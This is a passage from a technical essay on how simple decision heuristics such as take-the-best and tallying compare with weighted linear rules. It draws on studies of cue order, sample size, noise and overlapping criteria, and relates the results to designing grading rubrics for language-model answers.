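Mistakes by take-the-best also tend to be limited in size. Baucells Alibés and colleagues show that when the weights add up to 1, its choice on the failing pair scores at most a third of a point below the better object, and the gap is that large when all three weights are equal. Picking (0,1,1) instead can fall short by almost a full point when the first cue has nearly all the weight. In general, if the object that take-the-best picks cumulatively dominates through the first r of K cues, the shortfall is at most (K − r)/K. With ten criteria and running totals that first turn negative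 at the ninth, the shortfall is at most 0.2.

### Longer lists

As the number of cues grows, simple dominance soon becomes rare, but cumulative dominance remains fairly common. The next table counts every pair of different profiles once. Its last column gives the score of a judge who picks the dominant object when there is one and otherwise tosses a coin.

| Cues | Pairs | One object dominates | One cumulatively dominates | Dominance, otherwise a guess |
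|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 | 68% | 96% | 84% |
| 4 | 120 | 54% | 92% | 77% |
| 5 | 496 | 43% | 87% | 71% |
| 10 | 523,776 | 11% | 67% | 56% |

For four and five cues, Hogarth and Karelaia sorted the possible weights into classes by how far the less important cues can outweigh the more important ones. In the most compensatory class, take-the-best was still correct in 94% of pairs with four cues and 91% with five, compared with 87% and 85% for tallying.

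Counting each pair once assumes that every profile is equally common, which is true if each object has each feature with a probability of .5 and the cues are unrelated. Answers from a good language model probably meet most of their criteria. If each answer meets each of ten criteria with a probability of .8, a typical pair will differ on about three criteria instead of five. Simple dominance, counting identical profiles as settled, then covers 33% of pairs, and cumulative dominance covers 81%. Baucells Alibés and colleagues found the same tendency for choices among up to ten options. They also found that cumulative dominance becomes more common when an object's features are positively correlated, which the later section on overlapping criteria discusses.

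Take-the-best can do better or worse on real collections of objects than these counts suggest. With three cues, the result depends on how often (1,0,0) is paired with (0,1,1). Hogarth and Karelaia invented a set of 16 objects in which 12 of the 120 pairs were of this kind, and take-the-best dropped to 80%, below tallying at 83%. In the four real data sets with three cues, the pairing was rarer than equal frequencies would imply, and in three of them it never occurred.

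### How much of the success comes from easy pairs?

The last column of the table gives a high baseline for simple rules. Choosing the dominant object when there is one, and guessing otherwise, gets 84% of the three-cue pairs right without weighting or ordering the cues. A score of 90% is much less impressive compared with this baseline than with the 50% expected from guessing alone.

Hogarth and Karelaia applied this benchmark to the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest, using at most the five best cues in each. On average, one object dominated the other in 54% of pairs, and the two had identical profiles in another 13%. All the simple rules make the same choice in the first group and guess in the second, so they can differ on only a third of the pairs. For the populations of German cities, the figures were 67% and 25%, so the rules could differ on only 8% of pairs. This largely explains why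 take-the-best and tallying had such similar results on those cities in 1996. Regression would also agree with them on the dominated pairs if its weights had the right signs.

If the targets had followed a linear rule exactly, take-the-best would have scored roughly 90% on these data sets and the benchmark about 77%. When Hogarth and Karelaia tested the rules on real targets, using pairs that they had not used to estimate the cue order, the benchmark scored 68%. Take-the-best, tallying and the mixed rule beat it by only 3 or 4 points. (The researchers divided the pairs at random and not the objects, so the same city could appear in both halves. These figures are therefore not directly comparable with the 71% that take-the-best reached in the original contest.)

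The averages allow a rough estimate of where the correct answers came from. For the benchmark to reach 68% overall, the dominant object must have been the right choice in about 83% of the dominated pairs. For take-the-best to finish 3 or 4 points higher, it must have been right in about 60% of the pairs where the cues conflicted. So take-the-best did only modestly better than a coin toss on the conflicting pairs, and most of its correct answers came from pairs that almost any sensible rule would get right.

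The lead seems to be small because the target is noisy. In one simulation, Hogarth and Karelaia created 16 objects, one for each four-cue profile, and calculated the target from noncompensatory weights. They estimated the cue order from half of the objects and tested on the rest. Without noise, take-the-best scored 91% and the benchmark 70%. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.40 to target scores that ran from 0 to 1, the figures fell to 62% and 57%. With a standard deviation of 1.00, every rule was close to chance. Noise also made the estimated cue order less reliable, which the next section discusses.

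*Regions of rationality* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2006) later extended the analysis to choices among several options and to numeric cues. Sensible simple rules again made similar choices in many environments, but which rule was used could matter a good deal when the cues were only weakly correlated.

Few-cue rules kept up with regression largely because the pairs were easy. Developers who compare a short rubric with a long one face the same problem. If most of their test pairs pit a good answer against one that is worse in every respect, the two rubrics will score about the same, and the developers will learn little about how the rubrics handle close pairs.

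### Fifty-one data sets

In 2013 Şimşek measured all three patterns in 51 data sets, including the 20 from the 1999 contest. The data sets came from fields including medicine, sport and transport, and each had 12 to 601 objects and 3 to 21 cues. The linear rule was a regression that limits the size of its weights to avoid overfitting, and Şimşek fitted it to data that excluded the objects being compared. Şimşek analysed each data set twice, once with its original cues, most of them numeric, and once after splitting every numeric cue at its median.

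| | Yes-or-no cues | Original cues |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs settled by dominance, mean | 51% | 25% |
| Pairs settled by cumulative dominance, mean | 87% | 58% |
| Pairs where the first differing cue agrees with the linear rule, median | 96% | 85% |
| *Accuracy as a share of the linear rule's accuracy* | | |
| Dominance, otherwise a guess, mean | 87.1% | 76.8% |
| Cumulative dominance, otherwise a guess, mean | 98.3% | 90.6% |
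| First differing cue, mean | 97.6% | 93.5% |
| First differing cue, worst data set | 78.9% | 51.4% |

The first two rows include pairs in which neither option is better, such as identical profiles. With yes-or-no cues, only 17% of the fitted rules had noncompensatory weights on average, and in 32 of the 51 data sets almost none did. Yet the first cue that differed pointed to the linear rule's choice in a median of 96% of pairs. Noncompensatory weights guarantee agreement on every possible pair, but a judge needs far less than that. Cumulative dominance produced most of the agreement without such weights.

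Cumulative dominance may account for nearly all of the first cue's accuracy. A judge who used cumulative dominance and tossed a coin for the other pairs reached 98.3% of the linear rule's accuracy, slightly more than the 97.6% for a judge who always followed the first differing cue. The first cue was therefore no better than a coin toss on those other pairs, about 13% of the total, where one object wins on a heavy cue and the other makes up for it on several lighter ones.

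These percentages describe how well simple rules imitate the linear rule, whose own average accuracy was 74% with yes-or-no cues and 79% with the original ones. On some data sets it barely beat chance. Şimşek also took the order and direction of the cues from the linear rule, whereas take-the-best would have to estimate them separately and might get them wrong. Şimşek says that simple rules can succeed by imitating the linear rule, but doesn't claim that they always do.

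The results for numeric cues are weaker. Two houses rarely have the same floor area, so the first numeric cue nearly always differs and decides the pair alone, however small the difference. The median agreement with the linear rule fell to 85%, and in the worst data set the first differing cue was only about half as accurate as the linear rule. Katsikopoulos, Egozcue and Garcia (2014), in *Cumulative dominance in multi-attribute choice*, also found that with continuous cues, cumulatively dominant options are common in only a minority of choice problems. A rubric that scores each criterion from 1 to 10 is closer to this case than one made of yes-or-no questions, so its designer has less reason to rely on the first criterion that differs.

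Şimşek also tested a shortcut for pairs that narrowly miss dominance. If nine cues out of ten favour A, A does not dominate, but it is still very likely to be the better option. With yes-or-no cues, also counting pairs where the odds favoured one option by at least about 99 to 1 raised average coverage from 51% to 58% for simple dominance and from 87% to 92% for cumulative dominance. The shortcut made a difference only in data sets with six or more cues.

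Lee and Zhang (2012), in *Evaluating the coherence of Take-the-best in structured environments*, asked a question closer to the one a grader would face. After stopping at the first differing cue, how likely is it that checking all the others would change the decision? They used the German cities and new sets of Italian, British and American cities, and weighted each cue by its validity. A change was unlikely when later cues carried less weight and early cues tended to agree with later ones, but often both conditions had to hold. Agreement varied a lot between cues. When only one of two German cities had hosted a major exposition, the other cues together favoured that city 92% of the time, but when only one was in the industrial belt, they favoured it only 37% of the time.

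### Two answers and four criteria

Suppose a grader compares two answers to a medical question on four yes-or-no criteria, in decreasing order of weight:

1. The answer names the likely diagnosis.
2. It tells the reader when to see a doctor.
3. It explains the risks of treatment.
4. It avoids jargon.

The four criteria allow 16 profiles and 120 pairs of different profiles. After the grader has checked the first two criteria, the question is whether the last two could still reverse the result. Answer A is the one that won the first criterion on which the two answers differed.

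| Verdicts on the first two criteria | Pairs | Pairs where the last two could reverse the choice |
|---|---|---|
| A meets both, B meets neither | 16 | 0 |
| The answers differ on only one | 64 | 4 |
| A meets only the first, B only the second | 16 | 6 |
| The answers match on both | 24 | the last two decide |

In the first row, the last two criteria cannot put B ahead. Even if B alone explains the risks and avoids jargon, it can only tie, and only if all four weights are equal. The grader can stop after two criteria without knowing the exact weights or the remaining verdicts.

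In the second row, A leads by one criterion. The last two criteria can change the choice only if B meets both, A meets neither, and their combined weight exceeds that of the criterion A won. For example, if A names the diagnosis but B doesn't, and B explains the risks and avoids jargon but A does neither, the choice depends on whether naming the diagnosis outweighs the other two criteria together. In the other 60 pairs, the last two criteria don't change the choice, but the grader can't be sure of that before checking at least one of them.

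The third row is the riskiest place to stop. A names the diagnosis and B says when to see a doctor, so the running total is back to zero and one more win would put B ahead. If B also explains the risks and the answers match on jargon, the comparison reduces to the failing three-cue pair again, (1,0,0) against (0,1,1).

A grader that always stopped at the first differing criterion would decide 96 of the 120 pairs after at most two criteria. In 86 of those, the last two criteria could not reverse the choice for any weights that keep the stated order. If the weights were noncompensatory, that would be true of all 96. For the other 24 pairs, the grader would need the third criterion and sometimes the fourth, so with a rubric of only the first two it would have to guess on a fifth of the pairs.

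The counts also assume that every verdict is correct. In most of the 96 pairs, the winning answer leads by only one or two criteria, so a single mistaken verdict on the diagnosis can make the wrong answer win. A grader that stops after the diagnosis never checks the later criteria that might have outweighed the mistake.

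## When does leaving cues out do worse than weighting them?

In the 1999 contest, take-the-best predicted new objects better than regression did, even though it skips the later criteria. Gigerenzer and Brighton explain this result by dividing prediction error into parts, one of which can grow when a judge uses more information.

### Bias and variance

Imagine many judges who use the same method, each learning from a different sample of the same size. The method's *bias* is the gap between the truth and the judges' average prediction. Its *variance* is how widely their predictions scatter around that average. With squared errors,

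total error = bias² + variance + noise

where noise is the part of the target that no method can predict.

Suppose the true value is 10. A crude method that predicts 8 from every sample has a bias of −2 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 4. A flexible method that predicts 7 from half of the samples and 13 from the other half has no bias, because its predictions average 10. But its variance is 9, so its mean squared error is also 9, and the crude method does better despite its bias.

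Gigerenzer and Brighton found this pattern in London's daily temperatures for the year 2000. They fitted polynomials, which can bend more often as their degree rises, to random samples of 30 days. A higher degree always gave a closer fit to the sample, but degree-4 curves predicted the other days better than simpler or more complex curves did. They then invented a climate whose true curve had degree 3. Degree-2 curves predicted it better than degree-10 curves, even though only the degree-10 curves could match its shape, because the degree-10 curves changed so much from one sample to the next.

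Any advantage take-the-best has over more flexible methods must come from lower variance rather than lower bias, because practically any flexible method can reproduce its choices. The rule estimates each cue's validity separately and ignores how the cues relate to one another, so chance features of a sample affect it less. Gigerenzer and Brighton expect this to help most when samples are small and the target is noisy.

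Ignoring how cues depend on each other when ordering them doesn't always help. One study compared take-the-best with a version that orders cues by conditional validity, using two artificial environments. In the first, every cue was as closely tied to the target as possible, and the cues differed only in how often they discriminated. Take-the-best did better there. In the second, the cues were uncorrelated and had noncompensatory weights, and take-the-best did worse. No linear rule can beat take-the-best in such an environment if it has the right cue order, but a judge who learns from a sample has to estimate that order. Take-the-best had no bias in either environment, and almost all of the difference between the two versions came from variance.

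### Simple rules as very strong priors

In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) accept that simple rules can beat regression but dispute the reason. In Bayesian inference, a judge starts with a *prior*, a belief held before seeing any data, and revises it as data come in. A few cases can override a weak prior, but no amount of data changes an infinitely strong one. Ordinary regression in effect has no prior, so its weights depend too much on the sample when the sample is small. Parpart and colleagues argue that Bayesian inference becomes tallying when the prior is so strong that the sample has no effect.

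In their *half-ridge* model, the judge knows each cue's direction in advance, so no weight can have the wrong sign. Before seeing data, the judge also believes small weights are more likely than large ones, to the same degree for every cue. The model combines this belief with the data and uses the average of the weights that remain plausible.

A weak prior allows a wide range of weights, so the data determine the weights and the result is close to regression with the signs fixed. A stronger prior restricts every weight to a narrow range just above zero. Once the range is narrow enough, all the values in it fit the data about equally well. The data then provide no basis for distinguishing a good cue from a poor one, so the average weight is the same for every cue. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter when comparing two objects, so equal weights give the same choices as tallying, however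 small they are.

A second model learns the cue directions from the data, and its prior controls how much it accounts for correlations between cues. With no prior, the model is ordinary regression, but as the prior becomes infinitely strong, each cue's weight comes to depend only on that cue's validity. If decisions in that limit are based only on the model's single strongest output, they match those of take-the-best.

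Parpart and colleagues tested both models on the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest. They trained each model on 10, 20 or 115 pairs and tested it on the remaining pairs, repeating this over 1,000 random splits. The half-ridge model beat tallying on all 20 data sets, at every sample size, when its prior had an intermediate strength. Even the regression end of the range beat tallying. Fixing the signs kept regression from getting a cue's direction backwards, which had been one of its main weaknesses on small samples.

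When the second model had to learn the cue directions from 10 or 20 pairs, the results agreed with the older ones. Tallying beat ordinary regression on 11 of the 20 data sets, and take-the-best beat it on 18. Intermediate priors again generally did best.

These results have a practical limitation. The researchers tried 21 prior strengths in the half-ridge model and found the best one from accuracy on the test pairs, whereas a judge has to choose a strength beforehand. Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2021), in *Robust Priors for Regularized Regression*, reduced this difficulty by changing what the prior favours. Ridge regression pulls the weights toward zero. Their models pull them toward those of a simple rule, by minimising

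(sum of squared errors) + θ × (squared distance from the simple rule's weights)

where θ sets the strength of the pull. If θ is too large, the judge ends up with something like tallying or take-the-best, which still predicts reasonably well. On the same 20 data sets, with 50 training pairs, these models held up at every value of θ, while ridge regression got worse at high ones. Pulling toward a shuffled set of regression weights did not give the same protection, so the simple rules must have contained useful information about the cues.

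*Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019) takes a similar approach, restating take-the-best as a probability model so that a judge can add prior information about the cues.

### Matching regression and discarding cues

Both sides of the dispute accept that a judge who uses few cues can match plain regression. The dispute mixes this with another claim, that discarding cues is the best a judge can do, which Parpart and colleagues' results count against.

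Take-the-best loses its three-point lead over regression but still matches it when the cues are the original numbers instead of being split at the median. Katsikopoulos and colleagues report that regression's accuracy on new objects rises from 68% to 76% with the original numbers, while take-the-best's rises from 71% to 76%.

Gigerenzer and Brighton argued that in some situations a mind would gain nothing from a more complex strategy, even if getting and processing the extra information took no effort. That holds if the only alternatives are methods that fit the sample too closely. But they also mention that ridge regression predicts better by accepting some bias, and it can do this while keeping every cue. They add that which method predicts best can change as the sample grows. Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022), in *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics*, describe simple rules as tools for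 situations of uncertainty, where the risks can't be calculated.

Parpart and colleagues concede that simple rules beat ordinary regression on small samples. They also accept that the intermediate models may be too demanding for a brain to compute, in which case simple rules would be efficient approximations. They deliberately leave out the resources needed to use information, so a developer can't use their argument to decide whether a twentieth criterion is worth another request to the grader. Tallying uses every cue, so the half-ridge results show only that ignoring differences in weight reduces accuracy. The evidence on skipping cues comes from comparing the second model with take-the-best.

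Weighting also has to be consistent to help. Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, estimated how well people combine cues in about 250 tasks. People who tried to weight every cue generally did worse than a suitable simple rule would have, unless they were unusually good at weighting. A formula that adds up separate verdicts avoids inconsistent weighting.

In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) proves that a judge who is unsure how reliable the evidence is should stop after a finite number of good cues if the goal is to minimise a quantity called expected free energy. The proof assumes that the judge gives enough probability to extreme levels of reliability. Because expected free energy includes a penalty for becoming more committed to a view of one's own reliability, minimising it is not the same as maximising correct answers. The theorem therefore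 doesn't contradict the finding that using all the cues, with restrained weights, gives more correct answers.

### Large training samples

More data reduce variance, which removes the main advantage of a simple rule. Parpart and colleagues show this with the house-price data from the 1999 contest, which cover 22 houses and ten yes-or-no cues, such as whether the number of bedrooms is above the median. Take-the-best predicted better than regression when both learned from 20 pairs of houses, but worse when both learned from 100.

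The training examples were pairs of houses, and 22 houses make only 231 pairs. A sample of 100 pairs includes each house about nine times, so the test pairs mostly involved houses that were already in the training data. In their other simulations, Parpart and colleagues also tried sampling objects instead of pairs. All the methods then scored a few points lower, and those closest to regression dropped the most. If the test houses were new, regression would therefore probably need more training data to overtake take-the-best.

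There is no fixed number of cases at which weighting cues starts to do better than leaving some out, and within a given data set it may never do better. In Brighton's reanalysis of the German cities data, take-the-best stayed ahead at every sample size, whereas regression clearly did better among Dawes's 861 patients.

A simple rule stops improving early. Katsikopoulos and colleagues trained several methods on as few as two objects, using 19 of the 20 data sets. Tallying did best with two objects, and take-the-best with numeric cues did best with three to ten. After learning from seven objects, this version of take-the-best was 74% accurate, two points below its accuracy after learning from half of each data set.

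A mild prior helped the more complex methods on these tiny samples. After one correct choice (R = 1) and no wrong ones (W = 0), estimating a cue's validity as R/(R + W) gives 1.00, which is far too high. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tried (R + 1)/(R + W + 2), which gives .67. With two training objects, this change raised naive Bayes's accuracy from 50%, no better than guessing, to 58%.

### Many weak cues

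Take-the-best follows the best cue even when all the others disagree with it, which is a mistake if the others are often right in those cases. Suppose the best cue has a validity of .80 and the rest have validities of .65. If the cues' errors are independent and every cue favors one option or the other, the majority of seven weaker cues is right 80% of the time, and the majority of eleven is right 85% of the time. Additional cues would help less if they overlapped.

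Gigerenzer and colleagues call information *scarce* when there are no more than log₂N cues for N objects. For eight objects the limit is three cues, because log₂8 = 3, and three yes-or-no cues are just enough to give each object a different profile. Martignon and Hoffrage showed, by counting all the cases, that take-the-best is more accurate than tallying in most of the possible environments with scarce information and fewer than 1,000 objects. With so few cues, tallying has little chance to correct one cue's mistake with the others.

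The opposite case is *abundant* information. If an environment contains every possible cue that is sometimes wrong, tallying ranks all the objects correctly. Five objects are enough to see how this can happen. Call them A to E, from best to worst. Exactly eight yes-or-no cues are right more often than wrong without being perfect. They pick out these groups:

B; A and C; A and D; B and C; A, B and D; A, B and E; A, C and D; A, B, C and E.

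A belongs to six of the groups, B to five, C to four, D to three and E to two, so tallying gets all ten pairs right. Take-the-best gets only nine. Its two most valid cues, "A and C" and "A, B and D", each distinguish between the members of six pairs and are right on five of them. Take-the-best makes the one mistake of whichever cue it checks first.

No rubric contains every possible criterion, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a longer rubric will approach perfection. Most rubrics also have too many criteria to count as scarce. Gunjal and colleagues' training method compared 16 answers to each prompt, so scarce would mean four criteria or fewer. Their rubrics had at least seven, so the theorem that favours take-the-best over tallying doesn't cover them.

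Extra cues are more useful when cues conflict. Hogarth and Karelaia describe a simulation by Fasolo, McClelland and Todd in which a judge chose among 21 options with six numeric attributes. One attribute was enough to obtain at least 90% of the total value when the attributes had unequal weights. But when the attributes were negatively correlated, so that options good on one tended to be poor on another, equal weighting did better with each attribute added.

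### Cues in the wrong order

The accuracy of take-the-best depends heavily on which cue it checks first. In their 2003 analysis, Hogarth and Karelaia tried all six orders of three cues on the 28 pairs from the previous section. The target again followed a linear rule without noise. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, with the cues numbered from most to least important. The mixed rule tallies first and uses take-the-best to break ties.

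| Order of checking | Take-the-best, noncompensatory weights | Take-the-best, compensatory weights | Mixed rule, compensatory weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 93 | 89 | 93 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 86 | 89 | 93 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 79 | 82 | 86 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 79 | 82 | 86 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 71 | 75 | 79 |

Tallying, which needs no order, scores 86% and 89% under the two kinds of weights, and the dominance benchmark scores 84%. Take-the-best does worse than this very simple benchmark when the least important cue comes first. A wrong order can do more harm when the list of cues is longer. With five cues, noncompensatory weights and the order fully reversed, take-the-best scores 58%, compared with 71% for the benchmark and 78% for tallying.

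Noise makes such errors likely. In Hogarth and Karelaia's four-cue simulation from the previous section, a judge with noiseless data always found the most important cue. The judge found it 54% of the time with moderate noise and 33% with large noise. Picking at random would give 25%. The judge ranked all four cues correctly in only 12% of cases with moderate noise and 7% with large noise.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues found that order mattered much less on real data. Across training samples, the correlation between take-the-best's accuracy and how closely its cue order matched the true one never exceeded .2. One likely reason is that one object dominates the other in so many of the real pairs. Some knowledge of the order still helps, as Minimalist's lower score in the 1999 contest showed.

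A judge without it can use what Gigerenzer and Brighton call a confirmation rule, checking cues until two favour the same object. If three yes-or-no cues each favour one of two objects, this rule picks the one most of them favour, whatever order the judge checks them in.

### Cues pointing the wrong way

Getting a cue's direction wrong does more damage than getting the order of the cues wrong, because the cue then counts as evidence for the worse object. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues trained take-the-best on only two objects, its accuracy correlated at .6 to .7 with the number of cue directions it got right. Two objects gave the right direction for a cue about 60% of the time, and ten objects about 80%.

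They then asked 50 students in Berlin to judge the directions of 51 cues from ten data sets. The students were right in 67% of cases. The researchers compared rules that used these guesses with rules that learned from half of each data set:

| Percentage correct | Seven intuitive data sets | Three counterintuitive data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best, learned from data | 68 | 68 |
| Take-the-best, each student's guesses | 65 | 42 |
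| Take-the-best, majority guesses | 68 | 42 |
| Tallying, learned from data | 66 | 69 |
| Tallying, each student's guesses | 64 | 46 |
| Tallying, majority guesses | 68 | 41 |

On the intuitive data sets, the students' shared guesses worked as well as learning from data. On the counterintuitive ones, which covered mammals' sleep, highway accidents and fuel consumption, the rules did worse than a coin toss. For example, many students reasoned that lower speed limits make roads safer, but the road segments with lower limits had more accidents. Pooling the students' opinions did not help, because most made the same mistakes. The researchers grouped the data sets after seeing which ones the students found hard, so the results show how badly the rules can do, but the share of counterintuitive data sets, three in ten, is not an estimate of how often this happens.

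Rubric writers also use judgment to decide whether each criterion counts for or against an answer. If they wrongly assume that readers prefer answers with more caveats, a criterion that rewards caveats will favor the worse answer. Adding more criteria based on the same assumption will make the error worse.

### Cues that interact

The rules so far treat each cue as good or bad regardless of the others. In a medical answer, recommending a treatment may help the reader if the diagnosis is right and do harm if it is wrong. Suppose the four possible answers rank as follows, from best to worst:

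1. right diagnosis, with a treatment
2. right diagnosis, no treatment
3. wrong diagnosis, no treatment
4. wrong diagnosis, with a treatment

The diagnosis criterion has a validity of 1.00. The treatment criterion is right on two of the four pairs where it differs, so its validity is .50, the same as guessing. But when two answers match on diagnosis, treatment determines which is better, in one direction if both diagnoses are right and in the other if both are wrong. Take-the-best therefore gets at least one of the six pairs wrong, and so does every linear rule. A positive weight on treatment wrongly puts answer 4 above answer 3, and a negative one wrongly puts answer 2 above answer 1. Better weights cannot fix this, but a single criterion that asks whether the answer recommends a suitable treatment for the right diagnosis might.

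There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. Hogarth and Karelaia left such effects for later research, noting Dawes and Corrigan's point that a linear rule approximates many other relationships well if each cue keeps the same direction whatever the other cues show. The treatment criterion does not meet that condition. In the closest test, the earlier contest, the Bayesian network beat take-the-best by about three points. That suggests a modest average gain on those 20 problems, but medical answers may contain stronger interactions than city statistics.

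### A different population

All the contests described so far drew their training and test cases from the same population. According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, take-the-best succeeds partly because highly valid cues stay valid across subsets of the same class of objects. Those cues may not stay valid when the class changes, for instance when a developer builds a rubric using one model's answers and applies it to another's.

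Hogarth and Karelaia constructed two sets of objects that show how much accuracy can depend on which objects are compared, even when the cue weights stay the same. The first set contains each of the eight three-cue profiles except (0,1,1). The second is the set of 16 objects from the previous section, in which (1,0,0) is often compared with (0,1,1). With compensatory weights, take-the-best scores 100% on the first set and 80% on the second. Tallying's score falls less, from 91% to 83%.

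The drop comes from a change in the cues' validities. In the set of seven, the most heavily weighted cue has a validity of 1.00. In the set of 16, its validity is only .75, and the second cue's is 1.00. The judge who scored 80% was still using the order that suited the set of seven. If the judge recalculates the order and checks the second cue first, take-the-best reaches 90%. No rule can do better on average, because 23 of the 120 pairs have identical profiles and can only be guessed. Training a model against a rubric can also change which criteria are valid, as a later section explains.

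### Signs to look for

All of these signs require pairs for which the developer already knows the better answer.

| Condition | Sign | Rules most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Large training sample | As labelled pairs are added, regression's held-out accuracy keeps rising while the simple rule's stays level | Take-the-best and tallying |
| Many weak cues | When the later cues together contradict the first one that differs, they are usually right | Take-the-best, and any list cut to a few cues |
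| Wrong order | The order changes when the judge estimates it from a different half of the cases | Take-the-best |
| Wrong direction | A cue's validity is clearly below .50 | All rules that fix directions in advance |
| Interacting cues | A cue's validity is high when another cue is present and low when it is absent | Take-the-best, tallying and linear rules |
| Different population | Validities from recent pairs differ from the original ones by more than chance would explain | Take-the-best most of all, and any rule with weights fitted to the old cases |

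## How much does another criterion add when criteria overlap?

In the earlier example, each cue was right 65% of the time and the majority of eleven was right 85% of the time. The 85% figure holds only if the cues make their mistakes independently, and rubric criteria often don't. An answer that meets "explains the risks of treatment" will usually also meet "mentions side effects", and a grader that overlooks one paragraph may fail the answer on both. When criteria overlap like this, the eleventh adds much less than an independent one would.

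### The arithmetic of overlap

Take k cues, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each correlates at r with the target, any two correlate at ρ, and the judge simply adds them up. With the target on the same scale, the covariance of the sum with the target is kr, because each cue contributes r. The variance of the sum is k + k(k − 1)ρ, because each cue contributes 1 and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρ. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of the sum gives the correlation between the sum and the target:

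R = kr / √(k + k(k − 1)ρ) = r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

If the cues were uncorrelated, R would equal r√k. The fraction under the last root is therefore the *effective number of criteria*, the number of uncorrelated cues that would predict as well as the overlapping set. Ten cues that correlate at .5 with one another have an effective number of 10/5.5, or about 1.8. However many cues the judge adds, the effective number stays below 1/ρ and the correlation with the target stays below r/√ρ.

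The table shows R when each cue alone correlates at .30 with the target.

| Number of cues | ρ = .5 | ρ = .3 | ρ = .1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .30 | .30 | .30 |
| 3 | .37 | .41 | .47 |
| 5 | .39 | .45 | .57 |
| 10 | .40 | .49 | .69 |
| 30 | .42 | .53 | .83 |
| Ceiling | .42 | .55 | .95 |

With normally distributed scores, a single cue with a correlation of .30 puts 60% of pairs in the right order. Ten such cues order 63% of pairs correctly if they overlap heavily and 74% if they are nearly independent. If the correlations differ from cue to cue, the formula still holds exactly with the average r and the average ρ.

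Some overlap is unavoidable because the cues all relate to the same target. If they share nothing else, ρ equals r², which is .09 when r is .30. The ceiling is then 1, so enough cues would predict the target perfectly. Only overlap beyond r² lowers the ceiling. In the last column, ρ is barely above .09, so the thirtieth cue still helps.

This arithmetic is slightly off for yes-or-no verdicts, because their spreads differ. A criterion that half of the answers meet has a standard deviation of .50, while one that 95% meet has a standard deviation of .22. When the verdicts are simply added up, the first criterion therefore has more than twice as much influence on the ranking.

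### What overlap does to each rule

Overlap affects the rules differently, as an example with two cues shows. Suppose the better cue correlates at .50 with the target and the weaker one at .30. In the table, only the correlation between the two cues changes.

| Correlation between the cues | Better cue alone | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .50 | .57 | .58 |
| .3 | .50 | .50 | .52 |
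| .6 | .50 | .45 | .50 |
| .8 | .50 | .42 | .53 |

Adding the weaker cue at equal weight improves prediction when the two cues are unrelated, but once their correlation, ρ, exceeds .28, the better cue alone predicts better. The best weight for the weaker cue is proportional to .30 − .50ρ, so it shrinks as the correlation grows and reaches zero at .6. Above .6 the weight is negative, and regression subtracts the weaker cue to cancel some of the irrelevant variation in the better one. A developer who allows only positive weights cannot make this correction and does best to drop the weaker cue.

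Regression also needs more data to find these weights when cues overlap, because the effects of similar cues are hard to separate. With two cues, the sampling variance of each weight is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the cues. The variance is 1.6 times as large at a correlation of .6 as at zero, and 2.8 times as large at .8.

Duplicate cues have little effect on take-the-best. If a cue differs between two objects, the judge stops there and never reaches the copy. If the cue doesn't differ, the copy doesn't either, and checking it wastes one step.

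Overlap also makes it safer to stop early. Baucells Alibés and colleagues found that cumulative dominance becomes more common when an object's features are positively correlated. Suppose there are three yes-or-no criteria, and half of the answers meet each one. If the criteria are independent, the one pair that take-the-best gets wrong under compensatory weights, (1,0,0) against (0,1,1), makes up 3.1% of all pairs. If instead half of the answers meet either all three criteria or none, and the rest vary independently as before, the criteria correlate at .5 and that pair makes up only 0.8%.

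So dropping a redundant criterion loses little, but leaving it in a tally can skew the score. Suppose a medical rubric has one criterion for the right diagnosis and three that reward advice to see a doctor, in different words. An answer with the wrong diagnosis and that advice beats one with the right diagnosis and no such advice by 3 to 1. The rubric's writer may never have intended the advice to count three times as much as the diagnosis.

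Repeating a criterion can make a rubric much less accurate. Suppose quality is the sum of two independent, equally important traits, and a rubric has four criteria that each measure the first trait perfectly and one that measures the second perfectly. The tally then correlates at .86 with true quality and puts about 83% of pairs in the right order. With only one criterion for each trait, it would order every pair correctly.

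Under the rubric-writing guidelines in *Chasing the Tail* (2025), writers should not penalize the same error more than once, and they should split any criterion that combines two requirements. These instructions can conflict. In the guidelines' example, a criterion about naming George Washington as the first US president and mentioning his two terms becomes two criteria, so an answer that never mentions Washington fails both.

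### How far do real criteria overlap?

Criteria can overlap heavily even when experts have tried to keep them distinct. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026), former management consultants scored 210 reports written by three AI research agents. They gave each report 0 to 3 points on each of five criteria: data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, execution precision and format. An experienced consultant had cut a longer draft down to these five to avoid duplication.

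The scores nevertheless correlated at .60 on average, from .45 for data integrity with format to .74 for data integrity with execution precision. By the formula above, the five criteria have an effective number of 1.5. Asthana and colleagues take the correlations as a sign of two or three underlying factors, but they have not yet run a factor analysis. Their correlation table looks closer to a single factor, because one dimension accounts for about 68% of the variation in the five scores and the next largest for about 13%.

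Some of this overlap probably comes from the reports themselves, since calculations based on invented figures come out wrong. The scoring may also contribute, because one consultant scored each report on all five criteria.

Although the criteria overlap, no single one would be enough to decide which reports to accept. Acceptance required an average score of at least 2.5, no zeros, and a pass on at least 80% of a separate set of factual checks. Among the 59 reports that passed enough of the checks, 12 were rejected with exactly one criterion below 2. That criterion was execution precision in five cases, data integrity in four and format in three. It was never analytical rigour or relevance. The low score may not have been decisive in all 12 cases, because another 13 reports missed the required average with no score below 2. Format correlates at .45 to .66 with the other criteria and so adds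 little to a ranking, but scoring it can still identify a report that is unusable because of its format alone.

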